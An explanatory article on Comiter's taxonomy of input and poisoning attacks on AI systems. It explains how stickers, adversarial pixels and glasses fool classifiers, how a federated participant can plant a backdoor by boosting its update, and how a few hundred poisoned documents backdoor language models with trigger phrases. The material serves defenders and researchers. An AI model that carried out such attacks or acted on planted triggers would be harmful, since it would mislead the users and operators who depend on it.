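# Marcus Comiter's Taxonomy of AI Attacks: Input Attacks and Poisoning Attacks

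## What the report classifies, and why the class matters

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system go wrong, for instance by preventing a content filter from detecting banned material or by making a self-driving car misread a road sign. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides such attacks into two classes. Input attacks alter what a finished system receives, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the system itself, usually during development. The distinction matters because the two classes exploit different weaknesses, and a defence against one may offer no protection against the other.

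When the report was published in August 2019, Comiter was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard, working on machine learning, networks and security. He was also a non-resident fellow at the report's publisher, the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. He wrote for policymakers, politicians, industry leaders and the cybersecurity community, so most of the text concerns who is exposed and what regulators should do about it. The classification comes first because the policy recommendations depend on it. The report has a disclaimer at the front that the views are the author's alone, so the two classes are not Harvard's official scheme.

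### How a stop-sign detector works

Most of the systems Comiter has in mind use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. His running example is the part of a self-driving car that recognises stop signs. Developers gather hundreds or thousands of pictures of stop signs, taken in different light and from different angles. A learning algorithm finds patterns that recur in the pixels of this dataset, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters. It stores the result in a file called the model.

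That stage is called training. In deployment, when people use the finished model, the car's camera supplies a new image and the model turns it into a label. The car stops if the image matches the patterns for "stop sign", and may speed up if it matches those for a higher speed limit. The model has only these patterns, with no concept of a sign or of traffic. The model is also an ordinary digital file, so someone who breaks into the computer that holds it can copy, alter or replace it.

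### Deciding whether something is an AI attack

Comiter defines an AI attack as "the purposeful manipulation of an AI system" with the end goal of making it malfunction. An incident therefore belongs to one of his classes only if someone acted deliberately and meant to make an AI system fail.

An AI attack must have a purpose, so accidents do not count, even ones that look just like attacks. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* includes the case of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the on-board system failed to detect a human in the road. Comiter remarks that an attack would have looked exactly the same, but there was no attacker, so this was a failure and not an AI attack. Likewise, a careless labeller or a broken sensor can fill a dataset with errors that do the same harm as poison. The system's behaviour alone is therefore often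 not enough to identify an attack, and an investigator needs evidence that a person was involved, such as tape that someone placed or a record that someone changed.

Because an attack must make an AI system malfunction, most harmful uses of AI don't count as attacks. Deepfakes, which are fake videos made with AI, don't count because the software does what its user wants. The report mentions them only as a precedent for how quickly amateurs can pick up a sophisticated technique once somebody packages it in an app.

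The executive summary refers to a "malicious end goal", but the definition in the body of the text leaves out malice, and Comiter's examples show why it should. Researchers have made glasses that degrade facial recognition. A kidnapper might wear them at a gas station to escape the police, and a Uighur in Xinjiang might wear them to escape state surveillance. Comiter regards the second use as protection, and puts "attack" in quotation marks when he discusses it. The two uses are technically the same, so anyone sorting attacks by mechanism should give them the same label and argue about the ethics separately.

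Comiter lists three aims an attacker may have. The first is to cause damage, as when a car ignores a stop sign and drives into traffic. The second is to hide something, such as terrorist propaganda that a social network's filter would otherwise block. The third is to degrade faith in a system. For example, an attacker could make a video alarm treat stray cats and blowing trees as intruders until the operator switches it off, after which a real intruder can walk in. This example suggests that one aim can serve another. The aim doesn't determine the class of attack. An attacker who wants to hide an aircraft from a military detector could alter the aircraft's appearance, which would be an input attack, or corrupt the detector's training so that it never learns to recognise that type of aircraft, which would be poisoning.

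Comiter chose the term "AI attack" himself, and it drew an objection within weeks. In the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the report "pretty decent" and said that the term was his "only quibble". He said the cybersecurity community calls these attacks "adversarial learning", so a reader who searches for "AI attack" will miss the relevant academic literature. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to check Comiter's examples against the original research. The more usual name for the field is adversarial machine learning. Wilson thought the problems were "very real" and described machine learning as surprisingly brittle.

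### Two ways to fool an observer

Comiter explains the two classes with a story from the Second World War. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted German commanders to expect an invasion at Pas de Calais. They put General George Patton in charge of the First United States Army Group, a deception force, and set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from there. German aircraft photographed the tanks, and analysts, who identified military equipment by its shapes and markings, mistook them for real ones.

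The balloons correspond to an input attack, because the deception was entirely in the scene and nothing was wrong with the analysts or their training. For a poisoning attack, Comiter imagines somebody hypnotising the analysts to close their eyes whenever they are about to see anything valuable, so that the fault is in the analysts even though the scene is genuine.

The comparison is good but loose in two places. An inflatable tank had to look like a tank to a human, whereas an attack on a model only has to disturb the patterns the model relies on, and a few stray marks or slightly altered pixels may be enough. Hypnosis works on analysts who have already been trained, which matches tampering with a finished model, but most poisoning happens earlier. A forged recognition manual that the analysts had studied in good faith would be a closer comparison.

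The story supplies a usable test for telling the two attacks apart, which is to find out where the attacker's change ended up. After an input attack, the model file is exactly what its developers made. Comiter stresses that even a highly accurate model whose data and algorithms have never been compromised is open to this kind of attack. After a poisoning attack, the file differs from the one the developers would otherwise have had.

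### Why the attacks are possible

Comiter traces both classes of attack to how machine learning works, and he names three characteristics that make it vulnerable. Brittleness is the one that makes input attacks possible. Learned patterns work well on images that resemble the training examples but may fail badly on images that differ even slightly. A finite dataset can't cover every way of altering a sign, so an attacker can always look for a variation that the developers didn't include. In Comiter's example, tape on a stop sign only has to disrupt the particular patterns the label depends on, not make the whole sign look like a green light. Even a person who had never seen graffiti would still recognise the defaced sign.

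Poisoning exploits a different characteristic, the model's sole dependence on data. A human trainee who saw a picture of a green light captioned "stop sign" would suspect a mistake. A learning algorithm of the kind Comiter describes has no background knowledge to check the caption against, so the model learns the error.

Opacity, the remaining characteristic, mostly helps attacks of both classes go unnoticed. It doesn't give the attacker a way in, as brittleness and dependence on data do. The most widely used models are neural networks, and in 2019 nobody could say in much detail what such a network had learned or how it reached an answer. "We cannot reliably fix what we do not understand," Comiter concludes in his Belfer Center report. For the same reason, an operator may be unable to tell a model under attack from one that is merely performing poorly. Simpler methods such as decision trees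 are easier to inspect, though Comiter notes that they generally perform worse. A decision tree trained on poisoned data would still be poisoned, however easy it was to inspect.

Comiter's strongest conclusion is that these weaknesses are not bugs and that nobody can patch them. Conventional vulnerabilities generally come from programmer or user errors, so code reviews and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) work as remedies. In an AI attack, the algorithm works as its designers intended, and the flaw is in the method itself. Comiter limits the claim in time with phrases such as "currently" and "at least for the foreseeable future", so it describes the methods of 2019 and does not prove that no defence can exist.

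A developer who discovers poisoned data can discard it and retrain the model, and Comiter recommends that militaries replace or retrain compromised systems. Retraining on the same clean data does much less against input attacks, because the new model will also learn brittle patterns.

### What the class tells a defender

Knowing an attack's class helps a defender make the weakness harder to exploit, even if nobody can remove it. Comiter borrows the ideas of confidentiality and integrity from conventional computer security. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read what they shouldn't, and integrity means that they can't change it. A loss of confidentiality helps with input attacks, because an attacker who steals the model, or steals the training data and builds a copy from it, can work out in private which alterations will fool the original. A loss of integrity makes poisoning possible,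 since the attacker has to change the data, the learning process or the model file.

Suppose several branches of a military train their systems on one shared dataset, as the Belfer Center report expects them to. If an enemy copies the dataset, the models are still sound, but the enemy can prepare input attacks against all of them. If the enemy alters the dataset instead, every model later trained on it is suspect. A defender needs to know which has happened, because copying calls for secrecy, while alteration calls for checking the data and perhaps training the models again.

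Keeping data secret makes input attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Comiter gives the example of a country that trains a system to identify an adversary's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the country collected the data itself, encrypted all of it and caught every intruder, the adversary could still assemble a similar dataset because it owns the aircraft. Secure storage doesn't fully prevent poisoning either, because an adversary who controls what the sensors observe can mislead them before any data is stored. Comiter therefore asks for data to be validated as well as secured. He wants users to ask of every dataset how an adversary could have manipulated it, whether the adversary knew about the collection, and how the data was prepared afterwards, since preparation is another chance to steal or poison it.

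These measures feed into his main proposal, "AI Security Compliance", which he models on the compliance rules for payment-card security. Before building a system, an organisation would test its suitability by weighing its value, the ease of attacking it, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and the alternatives. The radar system might well fail this test. Comiter thinks a social network's extremism filter would pass, because nothing else works at that scale and a defeated filter leaves the network no worse off than having none. That last point seems too generous, since a network that trusts its filter may employ fewer human reviewers, though he does recommend periodic human audits.

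While building and running the system, the organisation would protect its datasets and models as carefully as its passwords and watch for probing. A user who submits the same image to a filter a hundred times may be a developer testing it or an attacker searching for a version that gets through. The organisation would also prepare for successful attacks by writing response plans and mapping which systems share which data. Comiter would make compliance mandatory for government uses of AI, companies that sell AI to the government and high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere.

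RAND, a US policy research organisation, describes three illustrative compliance models for AI security: government-enforced standards for developers of high-risk models, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies firms. Comiter's plan resembles a combination of the two government models, but he ties the private-sector duty to how risky the application is, whereas RAND's standards regime ties it to the developer of a high-risk model.

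Comiter concedes that this secrecy conflicts with the habits of the open-source movement and with a federal research plan that called on agencies to share their data. More seriously, it hampers outsiders who want to check whether a system is fair, since they often rely on published datasets, methods and models, or on open access for queries. He admits that anyone worried about attacks should avoid those same practices. His example is software that helps determine bond for criminal defendants, where the public has a strong claim to both fairness and security. He suggests restricting audits to a trusted third party, which would keep the data from attackers, but defendants would have to rely on an auditor whose evidence they can't examine.

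## Classifying an input attack

Comiter sorts input attacks along two axes. Format records whether the thing the attacker alters is physical, such as a road sign, or digital, such as an image file. Perceivability records whether a human can notice the alteration. His report has an example for each combination:

| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceivable** | Tape on a stop sign | Glasses drawn onto a photograph |
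| **Imperceivable** | 3D-printed turtle | Panda image with altered pixels |

The attacker's access also matters, since an attack that is easy with a copy of the model may be very hard without one.

### Physical or digital

A digital file reaches the model exactly as the attacker left it, but a physical object has to pass through a camera or microphone first, which loses fine detail. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this loss in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), while attacking face recognition. When they edited digital photographs directly, changes averaging 1.7 units per pixel across the face defeated the model every time. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have overwhelmed such small changes.

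They therefore moved the pattern to the frames of a pair of glasses, where it could be much coarser and still look like something people wear. When they edited the frames onto photographs, the attack succeeded on every attempt in five of six experiments and on about 92% of attempts in the other. Three of the researchers then printed frames, at about 22 cents a pair, and wore them in front of a camera. All three avoided recognition in at least 80% of their images, though one needed larger frames. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on who was imitating whom. Some of those successes were marginal, and when the researchers made the model reject matches below a confidence threshold, one rate fell from 88% to 48% and the two lowest fell to zero. The conditions also favoured the attack, with steady indoor light, a fixed distance and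 full knowledge of the model.

So the same kind of glasses can be used in a physical or a digital attack, and Comiter includes both. His printed glasses come from this experiment, and his celebrity photograph comes from the group's follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair* (2016) reported a 100% success rate against Face++, a commercial face-recognition system, but added that the researchers had edited the glasses onto a picture. That result came from a digital attack, so it is little evidence of how well the glasses would work on someone walking past a camera.

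*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the target, such as a sign. Comiter describes physical attacks as alterations to the target, which doesn't quite cover the sticker. But the sticker is a physical object and the attack leaves the model file intact, so "physical input attack" still seems the right label.

### Perceivable or not

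The stop sign is Comiter's main example of a perceivable attack. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained two sign classifiers and searched for stickers that would make both misclassify a real stop sign. They first allowed changes anywhere on the face of the sign, to find where changes most affected the classification. Then they confined the pattern to those regions, in shapes that resemble graffiti. They optimised it over many photographs from different distances and angles, and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce.

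The stickers made one classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The other labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

Comiter says the sign turns into a green light, but neither classifier gave that answer. The first couldn't have, because its only possible outputs were 17 kinds of road sign. He also describes a single two-inch piece of white tape, whereas the experiment used a set of black and white stickers. These errors don't change which cell the attack belongs in. More importantly, he doesn't mention that the researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier, whereas a real car has to find the sign itself. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the classifiers' average rates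 of giving the chosen wrong answer fell to 70% and 60%.

Anyone can see the stickers on the sign, but Comiter argues that people are used to vandalised signs and won't care, so an attack can be perceivable without seeming suspicious.

The turtle is harder to classify. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues wanted to make an object that would fool a model from any side. Their method simulates many viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors, and searches for the surface pattern that best fools the model on average across them, with a penalty for visible change. They chose "rifle" at random as the wrong label and 3D-printed the turtle. In 100 photographs, the model classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times, as some other wrong object 16 times and correctly twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled that way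 59 times, as some other wrong object 31 times and correctly 10 times.

Comiter files the turtle under imperceivable attacks, although he also calls it "nearly invisible". Athalye and colleagues concede that some of their examples have noticeable changes, and that an object which must work from many viewpoints generally needs larger ones. A viewer would see the pattern on the shell but would have no ordinary turtle to compare it with. A fair and consistent test would compare the altered object with the original, which would probably move the turtle to the perceivable row. Another of Comiter's examples, sounds too high for people to hear that a voice assistant's microphone still picks up, fits the physical, imperceivable cell better.

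### Why tiny changes are enough

The panda, which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), easily passes the side-by-side test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Comiter cites this paper for the idea, but the discovery is older. Athalye and colleagues credit two 2013 papers, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Biggio and colleagues.

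The panda paper added a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is and which training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every pixel shifts by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

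A simple linear model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 features (here, pixel values) by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as a panda if the total is positive. The weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.007. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by an average of only 0.007 × 0.1 = 0.0007, but all 10,000 together lower it by 7, so an image that scored +3 now scores −4 and is no longer classified as a panda.

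Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out. If all the weights had size 0.1, the noise would typically move the score by about 0.07, a hundredth as much as the attack. The attack's effect also grows with the number of features, while the change to each feature stays the same. With a million features, the attack would shift the score by 700.

Earlier explanations had blamed neural networks' vulnerability on their extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that designers make networks behave fairly linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that this leaves them exposed. In the panda example, the limit on the change to each pixel, ε, was 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) confirms. Comiter's report incorrectly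 gives the label as "monkey" (gibbons are apes), but the error is harmless.

The panda is only one example, but researchers have also measured how often the method works. Another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives error rates of 63–69% for it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misread 89.4% of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They used a much larger ε there, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such digits but can see that they have been altered, so the changes this formula produces are not always imperceivable.

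### What the attacker has

Comiter describes four levels of access. An attack is easiest when the attacker has the model and can calculate the alteration directly, which researchers call a white-box attack. The experiments with the stop sign, the turtle, the panda and the printed glasses were all white-box attacks, so their success rates are close to a best case for the attacker.

At the next level the attacker has the training data, or can collect something similar, and uses it to build a copy of the model. Comiter says that attacks made on copies are "easily transferable" to the original. He cites *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs to fool one network and showed them to four others. The other networks got between 5% and 39% of the pictures right, depending on the pair of networks, so most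 of the alterations transferred. These alterations had to be fairly large, because nearly invisible ones fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

Whether an image made on one model also fools another depends partly on what the attacker wants. Such images often caused some error on the second model, but almost never the particular error the attacker had chosen. Liu and colleagues addressed this by making images that fooled several models at once. Some of these also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and data they had never seen. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) improved on this, reporting an average success rate above 98% with images made on four models, though that average includes results on those same four models.

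At the third level, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, as a customer of an online AI service can. Papernot and colleagues had shown by 2016 that this could be enough for an attack. They used a service's answers to label their own training set, trained a substitute model on it, and made inputs that fooled the substitute. Those inputs also worked against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

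In Comiter's hardest case, the attacker has nothing to work from and proceeds by trial and error, for instance by uploading random variations of a banned image until one stays up. But whether an image stays up is itself an output. It would be clearer to say that the attacker gets detailed answers at the third level and only a final decision at the fourth. Someone who puts tape on a road sign, hoping that a passing car will misread it, may not learn even the decision.

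### Whether such attacks are practical

Comiter expects the objection that these attacks take too much skill, and he answers it with the precedent of deepfake apps. Software for crafting AI attacks already existed in 2019, and he thought turning it into a one-click tool would be "a weekend project". This is convincing for attacks on online services, since a tool could query the service and keep adjusting the image. It's less convincing for physical attacks, because someone taping a stop sign doesn't know what model the next car is running and can't check the result on a screen, as someone making a deepfake can.

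Evidence on real cars was mixed from the start. Lu and colleagues found that the stickered stop signs did not fool standard detectors, which locate a sign in a scene as well as naming it (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), published a month before Comiter's report, described altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road.

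Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They took three published methods for hiding signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used two publicly available models to generate the patterns. They then drove four recent cars from popular brands past the altered signs, three times for each combination. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two succeeded on every run, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

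Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign for as little as a second, they kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were ten such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed about 35% of the time. When the researchers rescored earlier attacks on this basis, the success rates of some fell from a reported 50–90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

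This memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted every attack and the vulnerable car had it. The study also leaves a lot untested, since it ran each combination only three times, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop, and gave the attackers no chance to tune their patterns to a particular car. The study does undermine Comiter's picture of a terrorist disrupting a whole city's traffic with a roll of tape, because the same pattern would have to work on many makes of car.

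Another objection is that attackers may not need such attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep changes too small to notice, and found no compelling one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Comiter's reply about easy tools doesn't meet this objection, because it doesn't explain why an attacker would use them. A better answer is his example, elsewhere in the report, of a user who wants to get a banned image past a filter and still have it look the same to other people. Even there, the image only has to remain recognisable, so the user could make changes that people notice.

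The real cases that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks mostly support Gilmer. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring logos. These are input attacks by Comiter's definition. They needed no gradients, and almost all of them are perceivable.

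### Whether anyone can fix the weakness

Comiter's claim that nobody can patch these vulnerabilities was already a little too strong in 2019. The panda paper includes a partial remedy, adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. This cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or higher, so the training has to use the damaging changes specifically. When the improved network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

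Progress since then has been slow. Many defences looked good until somebody designed an attack specifically to beat them. For example, Athalye and colleagues showed that their turtle method also defeats defences that randomly transform each image before the model sees it, because the attacker can include those transformations in the simulation. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy against strong attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Ordinary models classify nearly all of these photographs correctly when they are unaltered. Language models have had similar problems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

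Some defences come with a mathematical proof. In randomised smoothing, which NIST lists among the main defences alongside adversarial training and formal verification, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. This guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The method takes extra computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses. Comiter's statement that there is "currently no concept of an 'unattackable' AI system" therefore still looks right for general-purpose image models, but developers can make attacks rarer and rule out some small ones.

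They can also protect the system around the model. In a report on attacks in military conflict, RAND notes that an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject pixel-level noise into a remote sensor, and recommends combining data from different kinds of sensor to reduce the risk further. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found is another example, although the manufacturers probably added it for ordinary driving reasons. If a car remembers every sign it detects, it is harder to hide a real sign from it but easier to fool it with a fake one, because the car only has to detect the fake once.

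## Classifying a poisoning attack

A poisoning attack changes the model itself, so classifying one requires identifying how the attacker reached the model. The Belfer Center report lists three routes: the training data, the learning algorithm and the finished model file. The route matters because a defender who has checked one knows little about the other two.

### Through the training data

Comiter describes two ways to corrupt a dataset. An attacker can break into the computer that stores it and replace or relabel examples that were sound when collected. An attacker can also influence how the data is collected, which secure storage doesn't prevent. Comiter compares the second method to an old intelligence story in which US officials learned that Russia was stealing pipeline-control software and planted a flaw in it that would cause an explosion.

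Influencing the collection of training data is easy to confuse with an input attack, because one alteration can count as both a poisoning attack and an input attack. For example, an air force that alters its planes' radar signature may fool the enemy's current detector and also corrupt the next one, which the enemy trains on the altered signatures.

To illustrate how an attacker can alter stored data, Comiter describes a face-recognition system that should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, and the system learns to identify Bob as Alice. Comiter gives no numbers, but a toy version shows how much effect each swapped picture has.

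Suppose the system reduces every face to one number. Alice's ten training images average 2 and Bob's average 8. The system gives a new face the name with the nearer average, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker replaces four of Alice's images with typical images of Bob. Alice's average becomes (6 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 4.4, and the boundary moves to (4.4 + 8) / 2 = 6.2. The system now takes an image of Bob that measures 6, perhaps because of poor light, for Alice and lets him in, but it still recognizes a typical image of him, at 8, as Bob.

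The attack does less against this simple learner than Comiter implies. Even nine swapped images would only move the boundary to 7.7. Adding four images of Bob without removing any of Alice's would have even less effect, because the boundary would stop at about 5.9 and the system would still reject the image at 6. But the damage is hard to see from outside. Alice still gets in and most pictures of Bob still fail, so a test on typical faces would find nothing wrong. Neural networks can also learn exceptions that an average can't, so an attacker gains much more from each corrupted example.

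### Through the learning algorithm

Comiter's example is federated learning, in which many devices each use their own data to compute an update to a shared model, and a server combines the updates. Phones can jointly train a keyboard's word predictor this way without uploading what their users typed. The data stays on the devices, which protects users' privacy but prevents the server from checking the data.

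A participant can of course poison the data on their own phone, so this route overlaps with the previous one. But the participant also controls the update, and that turns out to be worth far more. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of whom the server picked at random in each round. The server added only a hundredth of each update to the shared model, so a single bad update would normally have almost no effect. The attacker therefore prepared a corrupted model X, subtracted the current shared model G, and multiplied the difference by 100:

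submitted update = 100 × (X − G)

The server's averaging removes the factor of 100, and adding X − G to G gives X. Late in training the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker's model more or less replaces the shared one.

The corrupted model contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen feature of the input. The model classified a car as a bird if the car was green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. One attacker, taking part in one round, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The rate then fell gradually as honest participants continued training. When the attacker poisoned only their own data for one round, the model didn't learn the backdoor at all.

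The image test was narrow, since it used rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out pictures per backdoor, and only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature. In the larger word-prediction experiment, with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers (0.01%) who controlled their updates were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Poisoning the data alone took at least 50 times as many participants, with the paper's introduction giving 400 and its results section giving 2.5%, or about 2,000.

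Comiter also cites *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) as an example of attacks that "generally degrade the model". In the paper's main experiments, however, one participant out of ten tried to make the shared model classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker, not to degrade it generally. By boosting its updates tenfold, the participant got the model to make that mistake with 100% confidence while still reaching good accuracy on everything else. The paper mentions only in passing a variant that leaves the model performing poorly. An operator would probably notice general degradation but is unlikely to notice a single misclassified picture.

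Bhagoji and colleagues also considered that a server might check whether an update lowers accuracy and whether it lies unusually far from the other updates. Their basic attack would fail both checks, but a refined version passed them in almost every round. In practice the server may be unable to run either check because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, newer federated systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update.

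### Through the finished file

Comiter uses "model poisoning" to mean altering or replacing the model file after training, whereas federated-learning researchers use the term for corrupted updates. He observes that tampering with the file defeats every earlier precaution, because it works even if the data and training were perfect.

It also contradicts Comiter's own account of poisoning attacks. He writes that they "take place while the model is being learned", and his definition refers to corrupting the process that creates the system. Someone who swaps the model file after two years of service does not interfere with learning or with that process. Classifying the attack by where the attacker's change ended up avoids the problem, because a swapped file then counts as poisoning whenever the swap happened. The timing is still worth recording separately, because an investigator can use it to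 decide whether to suspect the dataset, the training code or the server.

### Backdoors

Many organisations pay a cloud company to train their models, or download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier can return a network that does extremely well on the customer's tests and misbehaves only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the method described in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to the desired wrong answer. The network learns to associate the patch with that answer, and later gives that answer for any image that contains the patch.

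Such an attack uses two of Comiter's routes, since the supplier poisons the data and the customer receives a poisoned file. Classifying the attack by the file is more useful to the customer, who may never see the data and can inspect only the file.

Backdoors are harder to classify as either poisoning or input attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. Two cars might misread a stop sign because of the same sticker, one because the attacker found a sticker that disrupts a sound model, and the other because the attacker trained its model to respond to that sticker. The scenes look identical, but investigators can tell them apart by showing the sign to a copy of the model that the attacker can't have touched. If only the suspect model fails, poisoning is the likely explanation. Cleaning the sign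 fixes the problem for the first car, but the second will fail again at the next sticker.

NIST's statement is also slightly too strong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors that a green car or a racing stripe can trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to add either one to the image. They also suggest a backdoor that makes a road-sign model mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every billboard carrying that advertisement would then be a trigger, and the attacker would do nothing after training. It seems best to classify every backdoor as poisoning, since the trigger is harmless to a clean model, and to note when the attacker also has to plant the trigger.

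An attacker who can add a patch to the input could instead use an ordinary adversarial example and leave the model alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call patch backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples for this reason. That seems right for digital images when the attacker knows the model. On the road, where altered signs have mostly failed against recent cars, training the model to respond to a simple trigger might make the attack much more reliable.

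### Poisoning language models

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. For years researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that bigger models were safer because an attacker would have to supply more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

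With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's. The same pattern held when the researchers adapted existing chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

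This differs from the face-recognition example, where each genuine picture of Alice moves her average back. A plausible reason is that the trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so training on clean text doesn't counteract the backdoor.

The result is less alarming than it may sound, because the backdoors were simple and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether they survive the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Still, the result means that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to risk, and almost anyone could publish 250 web pages.

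Adding clean data can even help a poisoning attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. They also added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps did not produce this effect.

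Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link the hidden German tendency to either. It favours the task, which is the stronger signal, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without the German tendency, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple statistical model expresses this as

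L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where L is the share of the behaviour that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 76%.

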